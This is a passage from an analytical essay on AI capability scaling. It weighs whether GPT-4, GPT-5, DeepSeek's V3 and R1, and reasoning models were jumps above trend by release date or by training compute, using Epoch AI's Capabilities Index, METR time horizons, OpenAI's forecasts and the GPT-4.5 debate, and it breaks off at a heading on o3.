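The two results are compatible because GPT-4 was a large step after a slow stretch. The horizon doubled only twice in the 21.5 months from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, then more than three times in the next 12 months, and the average over the whole period was close to normal. AI Impacts would call GPT-4's lead robust only if the earlier trend were clear, and three models with wide error bars don't establish that.

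### The index before and after March 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives even less information about the years before GPT-4. Its standard version starts in 2023, and Epoch AI regards GPT-4 as the first true frontier model in it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) extends the index back a year by adding one result, for GPT-3.5.

A longer version, which Epoch AI fitted for a trend analysis, starts in December 2021. In that version GPT-4 scores 7.2 points above GPT-3.5, which came a year earlier. Only four models set records before GPT-4, all within about three months, so the earlier points give no usable yearly rate. Epoch AI's line through the record-setting models up to April 2024 rises by about 8 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11). Compared with that rate, the step to GPT-4 was an ordinary year's progress, although GPT-4 is one of the models the line was fitted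 to.

The intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap, and Epoch AI advises caution with scores for models from before 2023. OpenAI's June 2023 update to GPT-4 scores 4 points below the March original, which is more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Either the update made the model noticeably worse at these benchmarks, or the index can't reliably measure a difference of this size.

In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2 (90% interval 120.8 to 130.1). The next model to set a record was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, on 29 February 2024, with 126.5 (122.1 to 128.9), so the frontier rose by 0.3 points in almost a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls GPT-4 "a genuine outlier at launch" and reports that no later model has led the index for nearly as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months, and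 the median lead since Claude 3 Opus has been about seven weeks.

Epoch AI fits a line to the record-setting models without long reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The line is at 123.0 on GPT-4's release date, so GPT-4 was 3.2 points above it, or half a year early. Claude 3 Opus was 2.7 points below the line, or about five months late. Both gaps are within the range that Epoch AI would expect from ordinary scatter. On this evidence, GPT-4 was a moderate step against calendar time, and during the flat year that followed, the trend line caught up with the frontier and then passed it.

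The flat year also looks less odd when capability is plotted against compute. Epoch AI describes Claude 3 Opus as similar to GPT-4 in training compute, so the two models are close together on both axes. A year of better methods still brought no measurable gain at similar compute, which is surprising. Perhaps OpenAI's methods had been about a year ahead of its rivals', or the index was too imprecise to show the gain.

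Epoch AI's estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus can't settle this, because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores. It recommends leaving such estimates out of any comparison of benchmarks with compute. If a model's compute is calculated from its scores, the model will appear to score about as well as its compute predicts.

### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI was in a better position than outsiders, because it knew its own compute and could train smaller models by the same method. Extensive tuning was not feasible in a run as large as GPT-4's, so OpenAI wanted to predict the result in advance. It describes two forecasts.

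The first was for the final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Lower is better. OpenAI assumed that the loss L depends on training compute C as

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because no model can predict text perfectly. The term aC^b is the rest of the loss. Because the exponent b is negative, this term shrinks by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute.

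Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor is 1.0 and b is −0.1. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 21% of the loss above the floor. A small run that ends with a loss of 2.0 is 1.0 above the floor. With 10,000 times the compute, or four tenfold increases, that gap shrinks to 0.40, so the forecast loss is 1.40.

OpenAI fitted a, b and c to smaller models that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, that limit is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly what GPT-2 used. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, it forecast the final loss by putting the planned compute into the formula, using no partial results from the run. The actual final loss was very close to the forecast.

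The second forecast concerned something more useful than loss, the ability to write working Python functions. HumanEval is a set of such programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI assumed that

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. If a model passes every time, the left side is zero, and the lower the pass rate, the larger the left side becomes. Suppose every problem in a group has a pass rate of 10%, which makes the left side 2.3. If each tenfold increase in compute divides this by 1.5, the pass rate goes to about 22%, then 36%, then 51%. The formula turns an uneven rise in the pass rate into steady progress on another scale.

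For this forecast, OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems because small models almost never solve such problems, and very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on the smaller models' results. OpenAI plots the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It says the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

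These forecasts are impressive because they extend three to four orders of magnitude beyond the data. They would have missed if the training run had failed or the method had stopped working at large scale, so they are good evidence that the loss was predictable from compute as long as the method stayed the same. The evidence for coding is weaker because that forecast excludes the problems on which a sudden new ability would have been most visible. OpenAI also gives no numerical errors for either forecast, and its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can't check the fit or add other models.

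The forecasts don't show that GPT-4 was on trend compared with earlier models, because every point on OpenAI's curves comes from a model trained with GPT-4's methods. If those methods were much better than GPT-3's, the small models would already have been ahead of older models trained with the same compute, and GPT-4 would have kept that lead while still landing on the curve. Epoch AI says in its guide that compute predicts benchmark scores within one family of models, but less well when the models differ in design, data or training.

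### A line through the earlier GPTs

To tell whether the curve shifted, we can roughly compare GPT-4 with its predecessors using their time horizons and Epoch AI's compute figures. GPT-3 used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2, and its horizon was almost four times as long. GPT-4 used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, and its horizon was 36 times as long. Had the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3 continued, GPT-4's horizon would have been about 27 seconds, but it was more than five minutes.

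Taken at face value, the data put GPT-4 far above the trend by compute but close to the trend by date. The uncertainty in GPT-4's compute doesn't change this, because even at the top of the compute estimate's interval, the line would predict a horizon of about 33 seconds instead of 27. The least reliable part of the comparison is GPT-2's horizon, which was too short to measure well. Its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.13 minutes, rounded to two decimal places. The data can't rule out a true horizon of about an eighth of a second, which would put all three models on one line.

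GPT-3.5 could replace GPT-2 in this test if OpenAI disclosed GPT-3.5's training compute. The horizon doubled twice between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and 3.2 times between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The three models are on a straight line if GPT-3.5 used about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as GPT-3. GPT-4 is above the line through the two earlier models if GPT-3.5 used more than that, and below it if GPT-3.5 used less. At 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is halfway between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a log scale, GPT-4's horizon is a little more than twice what the line predicts.

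After pretraining GPT-4, OpenAI adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers are used to train the model. On average, the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this step. The exam results, and any improvement in method behind them, therefore come mainly from pretraining. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the results is due to the amount of compute and how much to the data or the design of the network.

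### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Even within one method, a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee that abilities improve smoothly. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text corpus. Only a few of those tokens depend on multiplying two long numbers, so a model could learn to do this without any visible bend in the curve. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that language models acquire some abilities abruptly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the change. If they are right, a model's loss can stay on trend while its abilities jump, even when both are plotted against training compute.

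A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these sudden changes come from the way researchers score the models. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right half the time, and mistakes are independent, it succeeds on 0.1% of the questions. At 70% per token it succeeds on 3%, at 80% on 11% and at 90% on 35%. As the accuracy per token rises steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Small tests make the change look even sharper, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will most likely score exactly zero on a test of 100 questions.

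This reply weakens the claim that nobody could have foreseen the change, since someone who tracked the accuracy per token could have forecast the steep climb. The climb is still real, because a user who needs the whole answer to be right gets almost nothing at 50% accuracy per token and a good deal at 90%. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval works similarly. In the ten-token example, the logarithm of the success rate is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy per token, so the success rate seems to jump while its logarithm improves gradually.

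A better choice of score doesn't solve the problem for multiple-choice tests, however. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how such scores are calculated, step by step, for five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write. The next step compares this with the probabilities of the other answer choices. The model gets a point if the correct answer has the highest probability, and nothing otherwise.

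The link with compute weakens as the correct answer's probability is converted into a score. On the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of that probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the probability with those of the other answers cut that share to 40%, and converting the result into points cut it further. Using the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore the link.

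The score is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. Suppose that with more compute the probability of the correct answer doubles from 2% to 4%, while the probability of one wrong answer rises from 1% to 5%. The model has become better at predicting the correct text, but it now gets the question wrong. A researcher forecasting the score therefore has to know how the probabilities of both the correct answer and the particular wrong answers change with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues think that scaling laws for wrong answers may be possible.

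Schaeffer and colleagues' study included MMLU, so the difficulty applies directly to GPT-4. An accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss would not have predicted its 16-point gain on MMLU, and OpenAI reports no forecast for that test or for the bar exam. Combining many tests may help. The study cites Gadre and others (2024), who found that scores on single tasks can be hard to predict, but that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends. An index like Epoch AI's could therefore look smooth while the individual abilities it measures change abruptly.

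OpenAI's own example is Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Models must judge whether a gamble was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The comparison included ada, babbage and curie, older models available through OpenAI's programming interface, so a change of method could have caused the reversal as easily as extra compute. The result is surprising relative to earlier models, but it doesn't show that an ability appeared abruptly as OpenAI scaled up a fixed method.

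In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to establish how far ahead such forecasts can reach. They added a term to OpenAI's formula for coding to account for errors that more compute doesn't remove. They tested the new formula on Pythia, a family of openly documented models with up to 12 billion parameters, using 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from MATH. They fitted the curve to models trained with less compute and used it to predict the result of the one trained with the most.

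On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. When each model had 10,000 attempts per problem and any success counted, the limit was about one and a half. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance across a gap of three orders of magnitude, but only on problems that the smaller models could sometimes solve, which it grouped by difficulty. The studies also differ in scale. The largest Pythia model used 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about the limit OpenAI set for the training runs behind its HumanEval forecast.

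Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the score from the probability that a model assigns to a written reference solution. The constants in this formula were stable even when they were fitted to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. The forecasts were about as accurate as those from compute alone.

The Pythia curve also shows how much a forecast depends on its method. With few attempts per problem, the error that compute doesn't remove is about 2 on GSM8K, which caps the pass rate at roughly 14% if the formula uses natural logarithms. GPT-3.5 scored 57% there and GPT-4 scored 92%. The conditions differed because OpenAI prompted its models with worked examples and had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data. Even so, someone with only the Pythia models and a compute axis would have predicted that no amount of compute could bring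 a model close to GPT-4's score.

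## Releases that outran their training compute

GPT-4's training run was about as large as the trend predicted for its date. Two years later, some models kept pace with the calendar trend while using much less training compute than earlier models would have needed for the same score. The clearest examples are OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. GPT-4.5, which came out between R1 and GPT-5, is a useful comparison because it used far more compute than GPT-4 and had no reasoning training. The scores below are Epoch AI's, from September 2026.

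| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Compute of the final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) | about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 (128.6 to 135.6) | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8) | V3's, plus about 5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) | undisclosed, perhaps 10 to 15 times GPT-4's |
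| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150 (fixed by definition) | undisclosed, very likely less than GPT-4.5's |

### GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 scored 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5, which was only 161 days older. But the record before GPT-5 was 147.5, set by OpenAI's o3-pro on 10 June 2025. GPT-5 beat that by 2.5 points 58 days later. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have gained 2.2 points in that time.

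GPT-5 was close to the trend by release date. Epoch AI's line through the record-setting reasoning models gives 150.1 for GPT-5's release date, which makes GPT-5 about two days late. This is partly circular, because GPT-5 is one of the 13 models used to fit the line. A line fitted to only the five earlier record-setters would have predicted 150.5, making GPT-5 about two weeks late.

OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more, based on costs and incentives. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training,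 tripling pretraining would add $400 million and tripling post-training would add $4 million.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match a model that cost $202 million to train. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model and a smaller total training budget.

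OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because post-training a larger model requires more computation for every experiment and a lot of high-quality data, which takes time to collect. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding.

This explains why OpenAI might have used less compute, but not how much less it used. The tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The dollar figures are also rough: a footnote puts GPT-4.5 slightly below Grok 4's $500 million, well above the $200 million in the example. So we can say that GPT-5 was ahead on the compute axis, but not by how much.

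That conclusion would probably hold even if Epoch AI were wrong about which model used more training compute. At the usual fivefold growth a year, a model released 161 days after GPT-4.5 would have used about twice its compute, or 0.3 orders of magnitude more. A 12.4-point gain would then be 41 points per order of magnitude, compared with about 10 or 11 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI is right, extra training compute explains none of the gain, whatever the vertical scale.

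Other releases followed the same pattern as GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, o3, scored 21 points more than GPT-4. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have reached 29 times GPT-4's by o3's release date. The largest training runs kept growing at about that rate, but they didn't necessarily produce the best models. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies.

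In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this period to be short. It cited an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in its example would reach $200 million in eight months, and further increases would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

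DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed enough about its models for outsiders to calculate their compute. According to Epoch AI, the company was close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, and this result caused turmoil on the stock market.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its network is divided into many parts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, the usual factor of six gives

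6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI checked DeepSeek's reported costs against the company's hardware and found it implausible that DeepSeek had understated them, as some people suspected. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chips (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). To finish in that time, each chip had to run at about 23% of its peak speed. That rate is unremarkable, and Epoch AI was more puzzled that the run had cost so much. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) instead used general scaling formulas to estimate the run's compute at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

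V3 already scored well for its training compute. It scored 6.9 points more than GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute, though it came out 21 months later and could use better methods. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is a fairer comparison because it came out only 20 days before V3. Epoch AI estimates that the Llama 3 70B models used about twice V3's compute, and Llama 3.3 scored 5.7 points less, although the intervals for their scores overlap slightly. Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage mainly to its architecture and suspects that better data also helped.

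R1 starts from the same pretrained model as V3. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by giving that model questions, having it write many answers to each, and rewarding the answers that were correct or, for code, passed tests. It then included cleaned-up outputs from R1-Zero in the training data for R1, which went through further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the compute used for these steps. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, training R1 took about 80 hours on the same GPUs, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours. Together, these steps added about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.3% of the 2.788 million used for V3's full training.

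Before DeepSeek disclosed these numbers, Epoch AI had estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning alone, nearly a fifth of V3's compute. It had to assume how many questions and answers DeepSeek used in each step, and warned that this was its largest source of uncertainty. The estimate was too high, since doing that much computation in the disclosed time would have required every chip to run continuously above the peak speed Epoch AI had assumed. The true addition in FLOP may even be below 5%, because reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

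R1 scored 6.6 points more than V3, and their intervals don't overlap. A 5.3% increase is only 0.022 orders of magnitude, so

6.6 points ÷ 0.022 orders of magnitude ≈ 295 points per order of magnitude

Even if R1's training had used a fifth as much compute as V3's, the result would be 83 points per tenfold increase in compute. Neither rate can be extrapolated, since ten times the compute would not have added 295 points. The calculation shows that R1's gain was a shift of the curve. DeepSeek used a small amount of compute in a new way, and that amount barely shows on an axis of total compute.

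V3's score also probably includes part of the benefit of reinforcement learning. During V3's post-training, DeepSeek had already used distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, to give V3 some of the reasoning ability of an earlier model in the R1 series. The gain over a model without any of that benefit would therefore probably be larger than 6.6 points.

R1 was also a jump by date compared with DeepSeek's earlier models. The company's models gained 8.5 points in the 233 days from V2 to V3, and at that rate R1's further 6.6-point gain would have taken about six months. R1 came out 25 days after V3, roughly five months ahead of that trend. However, a trend based on only two earlier models is very weak.

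OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024 with a score of 142.7. DeepSeek's R1 came out 34 days later and scored 3 points less, so it doesn't appear in a graph of the best score to date. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models was at 142.3 on R1's release date, which put R1 about two months behind the trend. People were surprised by how cheaply a company with little compute had come close to the leader.

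### The dispute over GPT-4.5

If GPT-5 and R1 gained so much from new methods, how much did plain pretraining still help at the time? GPT-4.5 is the best available test. Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative argued about it with several commenters in October 2025 under his post *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025).

Ord assumed that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while a commenter called Sharmake put it at 15 times. Another commenter, Noah Birnbaum, quoted a calculation by Vladimir Nesov, who assumed that OpenAI had run 100,000 H100 chips for three months at 40% of their peak speed. On those assumptions, the run would have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

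Ord considered GPT-4.5 a disappointing return on that compute. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, people were amazed and researchers needed entirely new benchmarks. GPT-4.5, in his view, climbed about half of one benchmark. Leaks suggested that OpenAI was disappointed too. It barely announced the model and withdrew it almost immediately. Ord asked whether OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the post-training that had improved GPT-4 after its launch. Either it had, and ten times the compute added little, or OpenAI apparently didn't think its most expensive model was worth the effort.

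A commenter named Peter replied that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. He considered this solid evidence that pretraining still brought the same gains as before. OpenAI then turned to reinforcement learning on smaller models because it brought larger gains per extra dollar, but that doesn't mean pretraining had stopped working.

Peter gave no scores, and a tenfold rise is hard to interpret without them, because going from 3% to 30% is a different achievement from going from 9% to 90%. Ord answered that benchmarks come and go too quickly to settle the matter, and he admitted that his own evidence was subjective. He also said he wasn't disputing the scaling laws for prediction error. He suggested that a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep getting better at predicting text without becoming more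 useful.

Sharmake thought people had expected too much of GPT-4.5, because the earlier steps that amazed everyone had used around 100 times as much compute, compared with 15 times for GPT-4.5. By Epoch AI's figures, compute grew 68-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or 1.83 orders of magnitude. On that scale, an increase of 10 to 15 times was only 55% to 64% as large. It was also slow for the time it took, since at fivefold growth a year, compute would have grown about 23-fold in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

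The index gives a more systematic test than either side offered. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4 and came 1.96 years later, a gain of 5.8 points a year, which is close to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without long reasoning. A line through the nine earlier record-setting models without long reasoning would have predicted a score of 134.9. GPT-4.5 scored 2.7 points higher, which put it five to six months ahead of that trend, well within the usual scatter. But the trend for reasoning models had already reached 143.8, which put GPT-4.5 about five months behind and gave people who had used o1 good reason to be unimpressed.

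The score rose 11.4 points per order of magnitude of compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 if compute increased tenfold, and 9.7 if it increased fifteenfold. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 it rose about 8 points per order of magnitude, on the longer version of the index and with GPT-3.5's compute interpolated. Returns to compute therefore don't appear to have fallen, but compute may account for a smaller share of the later gain, because OpenAI had two years to improve its methods before GPT-4.5 and only one before GPT-4.

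To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, we need to compare GPT-4.5 with a model from about the same date that used less compute. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.8 three weeks before GPT-4.5's release, so Google had already gained 9.6 of the 11.4 points. If Gemini was one of the many leading models that used less than three times GPT-4's compute, OpenAI used at least three to five times as much compute as Google for a score 1.8 points higher. That is at most 3.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which supports Ord's view, although the two models' intervals overlap and they come from different companies.

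A comparison with OpenAI's previous model suggests otherwise. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.4, 8.3 points less than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4o used about as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI gained 7 to 8 points per order of magnitude of compute, close to the return on the step to GPT-4. On this comparison, Peter is right that pretraining still worked. The return looks poor when GPT-4.5 is compared with Google's best model instead, and nobody can tell which comparison is fairer without compute figures for Gemini and GPT-4o.

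R1 is stronger evidence against spending on pretraining alone. It came out five weeks before GPT-4.5 and scored 2.1 points higher. If Nesov's assumptions are right, it also used about a ninetieth of the compute. The intervals overlap, so the two may have been equal, but even a tie would be remarkable with so much less compute.

Ord and Peter read OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model differently. Peter thinks post-training offered better returns at the margin, and Epoch AI says the same in its account of GPT-5. Ord had asked why OpenAI didn't make GPT-4.5 a reasoning model as well. If doing so would have been too slow or expensive, he considers that a serious flaw in scaling up. They could both be right, because extra pretraining can raise a model's score by the usual amount and still be a poor way to build a product.

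### Compute outside the final run

All these comparisons count only the final training run. Before that run, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%.

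These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ. Chips often sit idle during experiments while researchers debug or wait between runs, so a dollar of research probably buys less computation than a dollar of final training. The estimates for the two Chinese companies also have wide error bars. Still, a compute axis that covers only the final run leaves out most of what developers spend to make their models.

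This matters more for GPT-5 than for the other cases. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because projections had its research and development spending on compute rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Counted this way, GPT-5 no longer achieved its higher score with less compute. But the projected increase in spending is only 1.8-fold, and at GPT-4.5's return of 11.4 points per order of magnitude, a gain of 12.4 points would take about 12 times the compute. GPT-5 would still look like a jump if final runs made up a similar share of the total for each model.

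A larger model may also have written some of GPT-5's training data. Epoch AI raises this as a general possibility and asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. Suppose GPT-4.5 wrote the data and we add all of its compute to GPT-5's. If GPT-5's own run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, the total is less than twice GPT-4.5's, which leaves a return of more than 41 points per order of magnitude. This method would also count GPT-4.5's compute again for every other model trained on its outputs.

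Hidden experiments matter much less for R1. DeepSeek first tried its method on a model with 30 billion parameters and doesn't say how much compute that took. Even if the disclosed 147,000 GPU-hours were only a tenth of what R1 required beyond V3, the addition would be 53% of V3's compute, and the gain would be about 36 points per order of magnitude. The gain would fall to GPT-4.5's rate only if R1 had needed about 7.8 million extra GPU-hours, which is more than 50 times the disclosed figure and nearly three times what V3's training used.

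V3's reported cost also excludes earlier research and experiments. V3 learned from a model in the R1 series, but R1's disclosed training used so little compute that adding a similar amount would hardly change V3's position. Adding the compute of a large outside teacher would change it far more. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, more than DeepSeek did, but they don't connect this with V3 or R1. If we added the training compute of a teacher of GPT-4's size, V3's total would rise about sevenfold, to slightly more than GPT-4's. V3 would then score 6.9 points more than GPT-4 on similar compute, which is an ordinary result for a model released 21 months later. R1's gain over V3 would still be far above trend, because R1's total would include the same added compute.

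DeepSeek could also save compute without copying any outputs. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can skip much of the experimentation by learning from publications, rumours, or the fact that something is possible. Four months before R1, OpenAI had shown with o1-preview that reasoning training worked. If so, companies that learn from others would spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive.

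The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 lacks a figure for how much compute OpenAI used to develop GPT-4. If compute for experiments grew faster than compute for final runs between the two models, the return on GPT-4.5 was lower than 10 or 11 points per order of magnitude, which strengthens Ord's case. The return was higher if compute for experiments grew more slowly.

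## Reasoning models against inference compute

Plotting capability against training compute leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use to write long intermediate steps for each answer. A model far above the trend on that plot may therefore be close to the trend when we plot capability against inference compute.

### The break by date

Growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 6 to 14 points a year, which suggests that AI capabilities accelerated. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether they had, using four measures: the index itself, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

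Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve using only the models released before a cutoff, then compared the curve's predictions with the later scores. It then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the comparison. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

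On three of the four measures, fitting two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models starts higher, which indicates a one-off jump, and rises two to three times as fast. Several smooth upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI got the same overall result when it changed which models it included, for example by using only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

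Only WeirdML showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted it best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much.

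In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and the line for other models was at about 132.6. This step of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

The date of the break is less certain. An earlier test by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, with a 90% interval that ended on 19 August, more than three weeks before o1-preview came out. If that dating is right, reasoning models arrived too late to have started the acceleration. But the test required the old and new trend lines to meet at the break, so it could not represent a step. The two lines in the September 2026 data cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. If there was a step in September 2024, a method that allows only a bend will therefore tend to date the break too early.

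The step is also hard to see in METR's time horizon. In the copy of METR's data that Epoch AI used, o1-preview has a time horizon of 22 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier, has one of 19 minutes. An October update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. The intervals for all three overlap, so the acceleration on this measure became clear only with later models.

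Even if we knew exactly when a break occurred, we would not know what caused it. Developers began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and long written reasoning within the same few months, and Epoch AI warns that these changes are correlated but not identical. To separate their effects, we need a horizontal axis other than calendar time.

### OpenAI's o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, contains two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-problem mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. One plots accuracy against training compute, and the other against test-time, or inference, compute. Accuracy rises in roughly a straight line in both charts, which have logarithmic horizontal axes.

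OpenAI also tested its models with different numbers of samples, meaning separate attempts at the same question. With 64 samples, the most common answer counts as the model's answer. The table includes GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | AIME, one sample | AIME, vote of 64 | GPQA Diamond, one sample | GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
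| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

When OpenAI drew 1,000 samples from o1 and used a learned scoring function to choose among them, the model solved 93% of the AIME problems. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest compute setting unless it states otherwise.

Neither axis has numbers on it. Readers can see that multiplying compute raises accuracy, but not whether a point represents one cent or ten dollars per question. The two axes probably also cover very different amounts of compute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *o1 a technical primer* pointed out that a company can survive spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but not on each answer.

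The training axis probably counts only the reinforcement learning done after pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers this from a later OpenAI chart that includes o3. The earliest version of o1 on that chart is shown with a ten-thousandth of o3's training compute, yet it scored about 25% on the AIME. If that figure included pretraining, the model would probably have done very badly at competition mathematics.

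The shape of the curve depends on whether the axis shows reinforcement-learning compute or total training compute. Suppose a developer increases reinforcement learning from 0.01% of pretraining compute to 1%. The model moves two orders of magnitude to the right on an axis of reinforcement-learning compute, but only 0.004 orders of magnitude on an axis of total training compute, because the total has grown by only 1%. Results that form a steady slope against reinforcement-learning compute therefore form a nearly vertical line against total training compute.

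### o3 on ARC-AGI

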